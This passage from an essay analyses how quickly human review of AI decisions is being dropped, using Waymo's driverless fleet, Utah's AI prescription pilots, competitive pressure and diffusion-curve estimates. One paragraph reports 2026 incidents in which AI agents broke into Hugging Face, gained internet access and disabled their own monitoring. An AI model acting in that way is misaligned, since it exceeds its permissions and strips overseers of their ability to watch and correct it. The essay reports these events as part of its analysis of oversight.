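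Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Its interim goal was 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

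Ridership has grown less smoothly. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to state data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But over the whole third quarter, it gave 3 percent fewer rides than in the second, after it had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, so the fleet may be growing faster than demand.

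No person reviews every decision these cars make, but Waymo's remote staff assisted its California cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. If each case took five minutes, supporting the 44,000 daily rides would take about 18 eight-hour shifts a day. Removing the driver therefore removes nearly all the supervision, though a company needs more staff than this average to cover busy periods and emergencies.

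A logistic curve that is far below its ceiling grows at a rate close to its slope, so growth of 50 percent a year implies a slope of 0.41 and a rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling in nearly 11 years. Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold in 14 months, which implies a slope of 1.4 and the same rise in just over three years, if enough passengers want the rides.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a gradual reduction in doctors' review of AI decisions. Under an agreement with the state, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew routine prescriptions. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI renews prescriptions on its own, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10 percent.

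In October 2026 Utah approved another pilot, in which AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

These stages can catch common errors but not rare ones. A system that made a harmful mistake in 1 percent of renewals would have an 8 percent chance of getting through 250 without one. If it made a mistake in one of every 1,000 renewals, the chance would be 78 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 renewals without finding a mistake. If they checked only 10 percent of renewals, the system would have to process about 300,000 first. Removing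 review therefore takes longer to justify when the possible harm is more serious and rare.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The state replied in Utah DOPL and OAIP's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state still added three new pilots in October, including the one for acne.

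### Competition and the reviewer

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition will push people out of decisions even if no AI system seeks power. As AI gets better and faster at choosing investments or suppliers, firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that don't, and managers who resist the change eventually lose out to those who accept it. Oversight may also fail because AI work will be too fast, large and complex for people to follow.

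Firms do face competitive pressure to drop human review, but the practice would spread slowly if it spread only because firms that dropped review grew faster. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of the automated check submit about 25 percent more finished code changes. Even if that were a 25 percent gain in a whole firm's productivity, the estimates by Dosi and colleagues imply that the firm would grow only 4 or 5 percentage points faster, and only for a year. Kulveit's mechanism would therefore have to work mostly through imitation, with managers dropping review because they see rivals do it or fear that rivals will.

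Narayanan and Kapoor reply that careless firms often lose out to competitors. They consider Cruise's loss of its license a major reason it fell behind Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously. They concede that firms race to cut safety when the harm falls on others, as American steamboat and meatpacking companies once did, but such races ended when regulation made firms bear the consequences. Their argument is more convincing for street crashes than for a slow decline in the quality of loan decisions, which customers can hardly see.

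*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like Kulveit's for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled, competition would still remove human review wherever AI is already good enough, but not elsewhere.

### What speeds up the removal of review and what slows it

Experience speeds up the shift to autonomous operation, because each session that goes well makes a user more willing to let the next one run unattended. It can also lead users to underestimate the risk of rare failures, since even 750 sessions without a disaster are compatible with a rate of one disaster in every 250.

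The option value of waiting to remove human review is small for a firm that could quickly restore it, and larger for one that would have to dismiss its reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. This makes human review harder to restore later, which makes its removal both faster and riskier.

Old equipment hardly slows the adoption of autonomous software, but Waymo has to pay for every car it adds. Both spread more slowly when firms have to reorganize to use them. Many firms use a manager's signature to assign responsibility as well as to catch errors, and they must find another way to perform both functions before they can drop the signature, much as AT&T had to rebuild its billing before it could replace its operators. Appel and colleagues also expect that some firms will have to do costly work on their data before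 AI has enough context for complex tasks.

Liability determines how much of the cost of a mistake a firm counts in the break-even formula. A firm that pays for only a tenth of the damage will stop human review even where mistakes cost ten times the true break-even amount. Full liability therefore slows the removal of human reviewers where mistakes are expensive. It could speed their removal where machines are safer than people, because keeping the human would then cost the firm more in damages.

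Regulation mostly slows the removal of human supervision, since a driverless taxi or an AI that prescribes medication needs permission that a human-supervised one may not. But a permit lets many users switch at once. California's approval in August 2026, for example, covered 18 counties. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers face wage rules, safety standards and payroll taxes for human workers but few equivalents for AI, which makes a human reviewer relatively expensive.

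The agent incidents of 2026 have so far slowed AI developers more than their customers. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. California later sued OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a different model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Yet Anthropic dropped its default permission requests in August and extended the change in October. The incidents may matter more if they weaken trust in automated checks. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them.

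### A range of timescales

The table extends several of these curves and adds two historical comparisons. The last row assumes that AI makes four fifths of reorganization work ten times faster and that diffusion speeds up in proportion.

| What spreads | 10–90 time | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI by U.S. firms | 8.8 years | Firms' forecast of 22% comes true; all firms eventually use AI |
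| Delegation of whole tasks in Claude conversations | 5.4 years | The slope between 27% and 39% continues; ceiling of 100% |
| Research led by Claude at Anthropic, under supervision | 7.4 months | Start at 1%; the remaining tasks are no harder |
| Rules that let Claude Code act without asking | 2.1 years | The share keeps to a logistic curve; ceiling of 100% |
| Driverless taxis, at the pace of Waymo's plan | 3.2 years | Cars, permits and passengers all keep up |
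| Driverless taxis, at California's recent pace | 10.8 years | Growth of 50% a year; rides still far below their ceiling |
| Removal of review at the pace of factory electrification | 20 to more than 36 years | Firms must reorganize first, as mills and factories did |
| The same, with AI helping to reorganize | 6 to more than 10 years | People and institutions hold up only a fifth of the work |

Only the rows on Claude Code and driverless taxis use data on the removal of human review, and they cover work where mistakes are easy to undo or one company controls the whole system. Hospitals and banks have neither advantage, so the last two rows are probably a better guide for them.

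None of these figures includes the time to reach the first 10 percent. If the United States could eventually support 400,000 driverless taxis, for example, Waymo's present fleet would be 1 percent of that number. Reaching 10 percent would take 1.7 years at the pace Waymo plans and nearly six years at California's recent pace.
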